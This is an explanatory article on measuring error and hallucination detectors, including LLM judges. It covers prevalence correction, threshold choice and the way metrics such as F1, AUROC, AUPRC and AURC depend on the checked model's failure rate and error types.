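*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that judge answers. The researchers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of human-labelled answers and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. In a simulation, they used a judge with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.90, 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. The usual 95% interval around the judge's raw result almost never contained the true value, except at a few failure rates, while the corrected interval contained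 it about 95% of the time.

The correction is least precise where the failure rate is low. If the example detector's specificity is 0.90 but the developer estimates it at 0.88, the corrected failure rate is −0.9%. An error of two points is easy to make, because a specificity estimated from 100 correct answers has a margin of error of about six points.

Several evaluations have had this problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge decided whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the labelled sample contained only three titles that didn't exist in it, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged nothing in a batch of customer transactions where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged share is zero, the formula cannot give a failure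 rate above zero, whatever the sensitivity.

Labelling the new model's answers directly is often better. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% and the developer wants an estimate within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Even with unlimited verdicts from the example detector, the developer would need about 6,800 labelled correct answers to measure its specificity precisely enough. Labelling about 750 randomly chosen answers from the new model would give an equally precise estimate without a detector.

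Lee and colleagues derive when the correction makes better use of a given number of human labels than an estimate from those labels alone. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, it does so only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. If both are below about 0.85, it never does. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

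A calibration set could still be worthwhile if it were reused for many checked models. The correction allows the failure rate to differ between models, which is its main advantage over reusing precision and negative predictive value. At a failure rate of 50%, 89% of the answers the example detector flags are wrong, as are 18% of those it passes. Applying those two figures to the model that fails 2% of the time would give an estimated failure rate of 26%.

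But the correction works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a condition that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. If the example detector's specificity were 0.85 on the new model's answers, it would flag 16.3% of them, and correcting with the old specificity would give an estimated failure rate of 9% when the true rate is 2%. Sensitivity can also change with the checked model, but this matters much less at a failure rate of 2%.

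The formula also becomes unreliable when s + c is close to 1, as it is for a detector that can barely tell wrong answers from correct ones. If both values are 0.55, the divisor is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the estimated failure rate. If s + c equals 1, the detector flags the same share of answers at every failure rate, so the flagged share can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

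*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a more favourable case. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97 on 164 labelled pairs. The divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was therefore 0.84. Even so, if GPT-5.4 had judged fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the corrected estimate would have been negative, and the procedure replaces negative estimates with zero. The estimate for the full set of 65,704 pairs also still assumed that both rates were constant.

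### Choosing a threshold

The most accurate threshold changes with the failure rate, but the most useful one also depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. Let M be the harm of a miss and F the harm of a false alarm. If an answer with a given score has a probability r of being wrong, passing it causes an expected harm of rM, and flagging it causes (1 − r)F. The detector should therefore flag the answer if:

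r > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the detector should flag every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

This rule works when the score is an accurate probability, but a score that is accurate at one failure rate is wrong at another. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on a model that fails half the time, so that answers with a score of 0.5 are wrong half the time. On a model that fails 5% of the time, the odds of an error before the detector runs are 1:19 instead of 1:1. If the scores of wrong answers and the scores of correct answers are each distributed as before, an answer with a score of 0.5 has a 5% chance of being wrong. To flag only answers that are more likely wrong than right, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95.

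Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the example detector's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 and reduced its specificity from 0.90 to 0.75. The following table shows the option with the least expected harm for each range of M / F, the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss.

| Failure rate | Pass everything | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
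| 1% | Below 12 | 12 to 149 | 149 to 743 | Above 743 |
| 5% | Below 2.4 | 2.4 to 29 | 29 to 143 | Above 143 |
| 20% | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 6 | 6 to 30 | Above 30 |
| 50% | Below 0.13 | 0.13 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | Above 7.5 |
| 95% | Below 0.007 | 0.007 to 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.4 | Above 0.4 |

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should ignore the detector at a failure rate of 1%, use the higher threshold at 5% and the lower one at 20%, and have a person check everything at 50%. A threshold that suited last year's model may therefore be too low for a model that fails less often, even if the detector works as well as before.

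The harm of a false alarm also depends on what happens after a flag. Iyengar examined a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. Discarding the patches that a language model judged more likely wrong than right lowered the success rate to 25.1%, because the agent lost some correct patches and had no second attempt to replace them. A false alarm does less harm when the agent has more attempts. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates the best settings from a small labelled sample, used no detector for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

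## How F1, correlation and ranking scores respond to the failure rate

A developer setting a threshold for one model can use that model's failure rate, but researchers comparing detectors usually want a single score that describes the detector itself. Some common scores change with the failure rate as much as accuracy does. Others stay the same but don't show how useful the detector would be on a particular model.

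The example detector, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, gets these scores:

| Score | 5% failure rate | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| F1 of flagging every answer | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which lies closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average does:

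F1 = 2 × precision × s / (precision + s) = 2πs / (π + πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

A detector that flags every answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision equal to the failure rate π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). A detector that ignores the answers cannot do much better on average, because flagging a random share q of them gives an F1 of about 2πq / (π + q), which is highest when q is 1.

F1 makes the example detector look best at a failure rate of 95%, even though flagging everything would score higher there. The detector beats flagging everything on F1 only if the failure rate is below (s + c − 1) / c, or about 78%. On Llama 2's responses in ReaLMistake, 80% of which were wrong, flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.89. In SILENT-Bench, the language model judge flagged all 64 successful runs and had an F1 of 0.93, while flagging every run would have given 0.95.

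F1 also depends on which answers count as positive. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the example detector makes 40 right flags, 95 false alarms, 10 misses and 855 right passes. In terms of these counts, F1 is:

2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 95 + 10) = 0.43

The formula for F1 doesn't include the 855 right passes. If correct answers are the positives, the right passes replace the 40 right flags in the formula, and F1 rises to 0.94 although the verdicts are the same. At a failure rate of 95%, the same swap lowers F1 from 0.89 to 0.32. Some researchers use the average of the two versions, called macro-F1. A detector that gives every answer the same verdict never scores above 0.5 on it, but the example detector's score still varies with the failure rate, from 0.69 at 5% to 0.85 at 50% and 0.60 at 95%.

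F1 already depends on the failure rate, and the threshold it requires can depend on it too. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for data with one rare class, sets the threshold so that the share of cases flagged matches the true share of that class. For a set of credit card transactions, it flags the top 0.17%. The number of flags then equals the number of positives, so precision, sensitivity and F1 all have the same value. This rule treats the compared methods equally, but it relies on a failure rate that a developer would rarely know in advance.

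### The Matthews correlation coefficient and balanced accuracy

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the correct labels. It uses all four counts:

(right flags × right passes − false alarms × misses) / √(flags × passes × wrong answers × correct answers)

On the Matthews correlation coefficient, a perfect detector scores 1 and random flagging scores 0 on average. For a detector that flags everything or nothing, the formula gives 0 / 0, which researchers usually count as 0. Swapping which class counts as positive doesn't change the score.

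For any detector that does better than chance, the coefficient also equals:

√((s + c − 1) × (precision + negative predictive value − 1))

For the example detector, the first factor is 0.70 at every failure rate. The second is 0.71 at a failure rate of 50%, but it falls to 0.28 at 5%, where most of the detector's flags are false alarms, and to 0.18 at 95%, where most of the outputs it passes are failures. A low coefficient can therefore mean either that the detector discriminates badly or that the model it checks fails very rarely or very often.

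*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates these effects with 20 cases and a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6. When the number of positives falls from ten to five, precision drops from 0.60 to 0.33, F1 from 0.60 to 0.43 and the Matthews coefficient from 0.20 to 0.17. Accuracy stays at 0.6 only because sensitivity and specificity are equal.

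Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is the accuracy the detector would have if half the answers were wrong. A detector that gives every answer the same label scores 0.5. The SILENT-Bench judge has an F1 of 0.93 but a balanced accuracy of 0.48. Finley's tornado forecasts were less accurate than never forecasting a tornado, but their balanced accuracy is 0.76.

The failure rate affects the margin of error of balanced accuracy but not its expected value. With 1,000 answers, the example detector's 0.85 has a margin of about 2 points at a failure rate of 50% and nearly 6 points at 5%, where sensitivity is estimated from only 50 wrong answers. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.825, even though the lower threshold would do less harm in many of the cases considered earlier.

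### AUROC and AUPRC

AUROC and AUPRC summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds. AUROC compares the error scores in pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. Ties count half, so a detector that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5.

If the example detector outputs only verdicts, it ranks a pair correctly when it flags the wrong answer and passes the correct one. This happens in 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of pairs. It gives both answers the same verdict in another 26% of pairs, and each of these ties counts as half. Its AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, the same as its balanced accuracy.

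Each comparison in AUROC uses one wrong answer and one correct answer, however many of each the test set contains. If the test set had ten times as many correct answers with the same distribution of scores, AUROC would stay the same. It would change if the additional answers were easier or harder to judge.

AUPRC starts from precision, which does depend on the mix. A common way to calculate it is to place the threshold at each wrong answer's score in turn, work out the precision there and average the results. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write both measures as averages over these thresholds:

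AUROC = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false-alarm rate / share of all answers flagged)

AUPRC depends on the failure rate π through the factor 1 − π and through the share of answers flagged. An uninformative detector has precision π at every threshold, so its AUPRC is about π.

| Failure rate | AUROC of the example detector | AUPRC of the example detector | AUPRC of an uninformative detector |
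|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

AUPRC still depends on the failure rate even if it is rescaled so that an uninformative detector gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The example detector would then score 0.21, 0.62 and 0.70 at the three failure rates.

Rounding can still make AUROC misleadingly low on a very accurate model. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) used an image classifier's probability for its chosen label as a confidence score. One classifier was right 98.8% of the time, and many of its probabilities were so close to 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 1, which produced ties. With scores stored in the usual 32-bit format, this rounding affected 82% of them and the AUROC was 0.86. In 64-bit format, the AUROC was 0.95. For a classifier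 with 94.4% accuracy, the format made no visible difference.

### High AUPRC without skill, and low AUPRC with it

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) shows how far AUPRC can depend on the model being checked. The study tested nine detectors on five vision-language models, each of which answered the same 4,392 questions about 366 images of the digestive tract. Another model compared the answers with expert-verified references, and any answer with a clinical inaccuracy counted as hallucinated.

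The table gives the results for two of the detectors, as percentages. RadFlag checks whether repeated samples agree, and ReXTrust is a probe on the activations of the model being checked.

| Checked model | Hallucination rate | RadFlag AUROC | RadFlag AUPRC | ReXTrust AUROC | ReXTrust AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 76.5 | 37.0 | 73.1 | 93.0 | 97.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.0 | 45.6 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 92.2 |
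| MedGemma-27B | 61.1 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 90.4 | 92.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 57.3 | 47.1 | 56.9 | 90.5 | 90.7 |
| Lingshu-32B | 44.1 | 45.3 | 39.3 | 91.4 | 88.9 |

RadFlag had its highest AUPRC, 73%, on the model where its AUROC was lowest, 37%. That AUROC is worse than chance. Given one correct and one hallucinated answer, RadFlag usually gave the correct one the higher error score. Its AUPRC was still high because 76.5% of the model's answers were hallucinated, and an uninformative detector would have scored about the same. On all five models, RadFlag's AUPRC was within five points of the hallucination rate.

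A good detector's AUPRC can mislead in the same way. ReXTrust has a higher AUPRC on LLaVA-v1.6 than on Lingshu, although its AUROC is more than 11 points lower on LLaVA-v1.6. Lawal and colleagues therefore use AUROC as their main measure. They treat AUPRC as comparable between detectors that check the same model, because the hallucination rate is then the same.

RadFlag's poor ranking probably stems from errors that a model repeats. On an image of the cecum, the first part of the large intestine, Lingshu answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples. A detector that measures disagreement among samples will tend to score such an answer as reliable. Lawal and colleagues found this level of agreement in 20% of Lingshu's hallucinated answers and 15% of MedGemma-4B's.

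The hallucination rates also depend on the strict labelling rule. If minor inaccuracies did not count as hallucinations, the rates would be lower, and so would the AUPRC of an uninformative detector.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) worked with a much lower failure rate. Their detectors look for the exact token, a word or part of a word, where a hallucination begins. In text from SmolLM2, a small open model, only 265 of 10,985 tokens (2.4%) began a hallucination. Their main detector reached an AUROC of 0.895 and an AUPRC of 0.36. That AUPRC is about half of RadFlag's highest figure, but 15 times the 0.024 that an uninformative detector would have scored.

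Comparing detectors by these multiples is misleading when failure rates differ, because the highest possible multiple is 1/π. A perfect detector's AUPRC would be about 41 times the uninformative value on SmolLM2's tokens, but only 1.3 times on MedGemma-4B's answers. ReXTrust is close to perfect on MedGemma-4B, yet its AUPRC is only 1.27 times the uninformative value.

An AUROC near 0.9 doesn't mean the flags are reliable either. A simpler detector in the same study had an AUROC of 0.90. At its threshold, it found 39% of the tokens where hallucinations began, and only 32% of its flags were right. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of only about 2%, but most of the flags were still wrong because the other tokens outnumber the target tokens 40 to 1.

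AUROC and AUPRC can also rank two detectors differently on the same text. Gupta and Buscaldi selected which layers of SmolLM2 their detectors used. When they switched to randomly chosen layers, the simpler detector's AUPRC rose from 0.33 to 0.38, but its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85. They trained each version once and tried only one random set of layers, so the result may not be typical.

### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

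Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that researchers should use precision-recall plots when positives are rare. They simulated two classifiers, both with an AUROC of 0.80. One ranks many positives above nearly all the negatives but places others far down the list. The other places most positives fairly high but mixes them with negatives at the top. The following AUPRCs are calculated from the score distributions in the simulation.

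| Classifier | AUROC | AUPRC, 50% positives | AUPRC, 9% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at the top of the list | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Weak at the top of the list | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the classifier that is weak at the top finds half the positives while raising 160 false alarms. With 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 false alarms for the same 500 positives. The ROC curve is identical, so a reader could easily think the classifier is equally useful in both cases.

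Saito and Rehmsmeier also retested programs that search for microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory molecules. In one test set, 111 of 13,555 candidates were genuine. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.89, but an AUPRC of only 0.05. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.77 and the best AUPRC, 0.11. MiRFinder would be the better choice for a laboratory that could test only a few candidates.

Part of this case is weaker than it seems. Saito and Rehmsmeier say the ROC plot hides the programs' poor performance on the harder test set, but MiRFinder's AUROC was 22 points lower there than the 0.99 it had on an easier set. A change in the share of positives could not have caused that drop, so AUROC did show that the new candidates were harder to tell apart. MiRFinder's AUPRC, which was 0.95 on the easier set, fell because of both this effect and the rarer positives.

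McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC when positives are rare. They define a ranking mistake as a pair of neighbours in the wrong order, and prove that correcting any such pair raises AUROC by the same amount but raises AUPRC more if the pair is near the top of the ranking.

Suppose a detector ranks ten answers from most to least suspicious, and the two wrong answers are in second and sixth place. Its AUROC is 0.69 and its AUPRC is 0.42. Moving the wrong answer in second place up to first raises AUROC to 0.75 and AUPRC to 0.67. Moving the one in sixth place up to fifth instead also raises AUROC to 0.75, but raises AUPRC only to 0.45.

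AUPRC is therefore suitable when people will examine only the most suspicious answers and false alarms are expensive. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC for comparing detectors without a particular use in mind, and also when a miss would do serious harm, because a developer would then choose a low threshold and mistakes further down the list would matter more. These recommendations do not depend on how rare the positives are.

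They also warn about test sets made up of groups with different base rates. Under certain conditions, the correction that raises AUPRC most is almost always in the group with more positives. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC benefited the 5% group more, and in a more realistic version it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. By analogy, a developer who tunes an error detector by AUPRC may improve it mainly on the kinds of question that the checked model fails most often.

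Evidence for this effect outside simulations is more limited. The proof assumes that one group has accurate probabilities and a base rate approaching zero. On four real datasets, McDermott and colleagues found mixed results where the groups' base rates were similar and a clearer effect where those rates differed more.

Researchers have often repeated the claim about rare positives without good support. McDermott and colleagues used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing, and another 135 cited only papers that didn't make it. *VAE-Inf* does cite Saito and Rehmsmeier, but wrongly argues that the more common class may dominate AUROC. Each positive carries the same weight in AUROC however many negatives there are.

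*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that AUPRC is usually lower than AUROC when positives are rare because it measures something else, not because AUROC exaggerates performance, as is often claimed. It adds that the rarity of an event is separate from the consequences of a mistake, and that no measure of discrimination, including AUROC, should be expected to reflect those consequences.

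Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that AUROC doesn't show how many flags will be false. AUPRC shows this only for the failure rate in the test set, and only as an average over thresholds, most of which a developer would never use. AUROC is therefore the better choice for comparing detectors across checked models with different failure rates. A developer who wants to know how reliable the flags will be should calculate precision at the chosen threshold and the expected failure rate.

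### Brier scores

The Brier score measures how accurate a detector's error probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, so lower scores are better. A detector that ignores the answers scores best by giving each one an error probability equal to the failure rate π, which yields a score of π(1 − π). This is 0.25 at a failure rate of 50% but only 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, so a low Brier score may only reflect a failure rate near 0% or 100%.

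The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the detector with that forecaster:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π))

The skill score is 1 for perfect probabilities, 0 for always forecasting π, and negative for any forecast worse than that. The corrected score still depends on the failure rate. If the example detector attaches the correct probability of error to each flag and each pass, its skill score equals the square of its Matthews coefficient and is 0.20 at a failure rate of 5%, 0.49 at 50% and 0.13 at 95%.

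The skill score falls much further if the detector's probabilities don't match the checked model's failure rate. If the example detector kept the probabilities that are right at a failure rate of 50%, its skill score would be −1.3 at 5% and −2.0 at 95%, even though its verdicts and AUROC would be as good as before. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) advises against using the Brier score to compare how well detectors rank answers, because it also measures calibration.

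### Risk–coverage curves

Some systems withhold the answers that a detector flags. Coverage is the share of answers the system still gives, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, which equals one minus the negative predictive value. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk, so lower is better.

A random detector has the same risk, π, at every coverage, so its AURC is π. A perfect detector ranks every wrong answer last, but coverage above 1 − π still includes some of them. Its AURC is therefore approximately π + (1 − π) ln(1 − π), which is above zero whenever the model makes errors.

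The following values assume that the example detector ranks flagged answers below passed ones and orders the answers within each group at random.

| | 5% failure rate | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC of a perfect detector | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| AURC of the example detector | 0.014 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| AURC of a random detector | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Relative AURC of the example detector | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

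A perfect detector on the model that fails 95% of the time gets a much worse AURC than a random detector on the model that fails 5% of the time. The same problem affects the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, where higher is better. *Operadic consistency* (2026) notes that this area equals the checked model's accuracy when the ranking is random.

Relative AURC, in the last row, is meant to measure the detector separately from the model. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies detectors to the identification of molecules, rescales AURC so that a perfect detector scores 0 and a random one scores 1. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, using the classifier's own probability as the confidence score gave an AURC of 0.0056 for the classifier with 94.4% accuracy and 0.00095, nearly six times lower, for the one with 98.8% accuracy. The AUROCs were 0.94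 and 0.95. Relative AURC works out at about 0.07 for both, so nearly all the difference in AURC came from the classifiers' accuracy. But relative AURC still depends partly on the failure rate, as the example detector shows.

Jaeger and colleagues nevertheless recommend AURC because it takes the checked model's accuracy into account. Their argument concerns detectors that require training or running the classifier differently, which also changes which answers are wrong. Such a detector could make the classifier worse by adding errors that are easy to spot, and its AUROC would rise as a result.

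Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with ConfidNet, a detector trained to estimate the classifier's confidence. Its developers reported a higher AUROC for it than for a method that runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Jaeger's team confirmed ConfidNet's higher AUROC on two image datasets, but also found that the averaging made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, the averaging method had an AURC of 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet, so its users would have seen fewer undetected errors on average across all levels of coverage.

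Other researchers recommend AUROC precisely because it leaves out the classifier's accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recounts their reasoning and adds the objection that a higher AUROC doesn't always mean higher accuracy among the answers the system gives. The two recommendations suit different comparisons. Lawal and colleagues' nine detectors all checked the same answers, so none could gain from making a model worse, and AUROC was a fair measure. If each detector comes with its own version of the model, AUROC alone could reward a worse system.

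AURC has another weakness, which comes from the way it weights errors. *UtilityBench* (2026) writes it as a sum in which each error counts according to its rank. If n answers are in order from most to least trusted, an error at rank j has a weight of:

(1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

With 1,000 answers, an error on the most trusted answer counts about 11 times as much as one in the middle of the list. Traub and colleagues show that this can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10, another image dataset, one system had a more accurate classifier and a higher AUROC than a second system but a worse AURC, mainly because a few of its 446 errors were among its most confident predictions. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC can magnify mistakes in the reference labels.

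Traub and colleagues propose a replacement called AUGRC. At each threshold, it counts undetected errors as a share of all answers instead of a share of the answers given. An error's weight then falls evenly with its rank, so the most trusted answer counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. The area has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × π(1 − π) + π² / 2

AUGRC always improves if AUROC rises or the failure rate falls while the other stays the same. It still reflects the model's accuracy as well as the detector's quality. The example detector would score 0.008 at a failure rate of 5% and 0.46 at 95%. Rescaling AUGRC so that a perfect detector gets 0 and a random one gets 1 removes the model's accuracy and leaves 2 × (1 − AUROC), which is 0.30 at every failure rate.

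The choice between AURC and AUGRC affects some comparisons more than others. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compares two versions of a method for vision-language models and reaches the same conclusions with either metric.

*UtilityBench* raises a problem that a different weighting cannot solve. Suppose two systems make errors at the same ranks, but one makes its most serious errors on the answers with its highest confidence scores. Both systems get the same AURC, and the same is true of any other score calculated only from the order of right and wrong answers, such as AUROC. Traub and colleagues' AUGRC can account for such differences if the calculation includes each error's severity, but someone then has to decide how severe each error is.

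## How the choice of checked model changes the errors to be found

Balanced accuracy and AUROC depend on which errors a model makes, though not on how many. In the calculations so far, the example detector has kept its sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 at every failure rate. A real detector would do so only if a model that fails 5% of the time made the same kinds of error as one that fails 50% of the time. Experiments suggest instead that stronger models' errors are harder to find.

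### Errors from weaker and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model checked answers from all 15, including its own. The test set contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions from 12 benchmarks.

Each model attempted every problem 64 times. A strong model's errors come mostly from hard problems, while a weak model also fails on easy ones, so comparing all their answers would have mixed the effect of the model with the effect of the problem. Zhou and colleagues measured sensitivity only on problems that all 15 models got wrong at least once, and specificity only on problems that all 15 got right at least once. For each problem, they randomly drew one wrong answer from each model to measure sensitivity, or one right answer to measure specificity. They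 did this eight times and averaged the results.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Sensitivity declined similarly for nearly all the detectors in all three subject areas. Specificity was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly as the checked model became stronger. Sensitivity also declined with a larger detector, with different prompts, and with two reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before giving a verdict.

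As a detector, GPT-4o caught more errors than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but the gap narrowed as the checked model became stronger, because both detectors missed more. A test on a strong model's answers could therefore make two detectors look about equally good even if one is clearly better on a weaker model's.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to a drop in surface-level errors, which a detector can find without solving the problem. These include contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and responses that never reach a final answer. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong responses for such errors, and it found them less often in responses from stronger models. In the examples they examined, a strong model typically overlooked a case early on and then reasoned consistently from that mistake, so its solution looked sound.

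Mistakes in the reference answers could exaggerate the decline, but they are unlikely to be its main cause. If a reference answer is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as an error, and a detector that rightly passes it appears to have missed an error. If Qwen2.5-72B were equally good at finding both models' real errors and passed 95% of correct answers, about four in five of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct answers to explain the fall from 0.68 to 0.17.

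### How accuracy can rise while sensitivity collapses

Suppose a developer replaces a model that fails 50% of the time with one that fails 10% of the time. The detector's sensitivity falls from 0.68 to 0.17, as in the mathematics test, and its specificity stays at 0.95. The failure rates and the specificity are assumptions.

| Per 1,000 answers | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 100 |
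| Wrong answers flagged | 340 | 17 |
| Wrong answers missed | 160 | 83 |
| False alarms | 25 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 0.815 | 0.872 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.815 | 0.56 |

Accuracy rises by 0.057 even though the detector now misses five errors in six. The stronger model's errors are harder to find, but accuracy still rises because the model gives more correct answers, which the detector judges well.

The developer can separate the two effects by changing one quantity at a time. Lowering the failure rate to 10% while keeping sensitivity at 0.68 raises accuracy from 0.815 to 0.923. Lowering sensitivity to 0.17 then reduces accuracy to 0.872. Changing sensitivity first gives different figures, because the fall in sensitivity then affects half of the answers instead of a tenth. Neither order is more correct, so it is reasonable to average the results from both.

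| Order of the changes | Effect of the failure rate | Effect of the kind of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate first | +0.108 | −0.051 | +0.057 |
| Sensitivity first | +0.312 | −0.255 | +0.057 |
| Average | +0.210 | −0.153 | +0.057 |

The averages also follow directly from a formula that uses the midpoint between the two models for whatever is held constant:

effect of the failure rate = change in π × (mean s − mean c) = −0.40 × (0.425 − 0.95) = +0.210

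effect of the kind of error = mean π × change in s = 0.30 × (−0.51) = −0.153

If specificity also differs between the models, the change in accuracy has a third part, (1 − mean π) × change in c. The three parts always add up to the full change.

Correcting for the failure rate removes only the first effect. A developer who measured sensitivity and specificity on the weaker model and adjusted for the new failure rate would expect an accuracy of 0.923, but the actual accuracy is 0.872. The error is more serious when the developer uses flags to estimate how often the new model fails. The detector flags 6.2% of the stronger model's answers. Rogan and Gladen's correction, using the old sensitivity and specificity, gives an estimated failure rate of 1.9%, but the true rate is 10%.

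### Problem difficulty and correct answers

Problem difficulty mainly affects how often a detector passes correct answers. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models and divided the problems into four equal groups. Specificity rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

One reason for false alarms is that detectors often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A detector whose own solution is wrong may reject a correct answer. In an analysis of GPT-4o's verdicts, 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems contained such a mistake. The rest must have had other causes, or mistakes that the analysis missed.

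A detector that judges answers by comparing them with its own can do worse than chance on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the detector always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer, so its specificity is 0. If the checked model also picks a wrong option, the two choices match about half the time, and the detector misses the error when they do. Its sensitivity is therefore about 0.5 and its balanced accuracy about 0.25, whereas a constant detector would score 0.5. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 0.5 on hard reasoning questions and explain them this way. The effect is weaker with more options, because two wrong choices are then less likely to match.

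Difficulty also affects comparisons between detectors. On one set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as detectors. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1. A model's ability to solve problems predicted its ability to check answers well mainly on problems of medium difficulty.

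In an ordinary test set, a stronger model can lower a detector's specificity because more of the model's correct answers are to hard problems. Specificity rose slightly with stronger models when Zhou and colleagues compared models on the same problems. Suppose a detector passes 95% of correct answers to easy problems and 70% of correct answers to hard ones. Its specificity is 0.925 for a weak model with 10% of its correct answers on hard problems, and 0.85 for a strong model with 40%.

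### Errors in olympiad proofs

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in more capable models. They collected 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in 2025. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling their 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier wrong step.

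The same three models then acted as detectors. All three found errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest at solving the problems, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results. But the hardest errors to find came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though GPT-5 produced more solutions that were fully correct than Gemini did. A checked model's failure rate therefore does not reliably predict how hard its errors are to detect.

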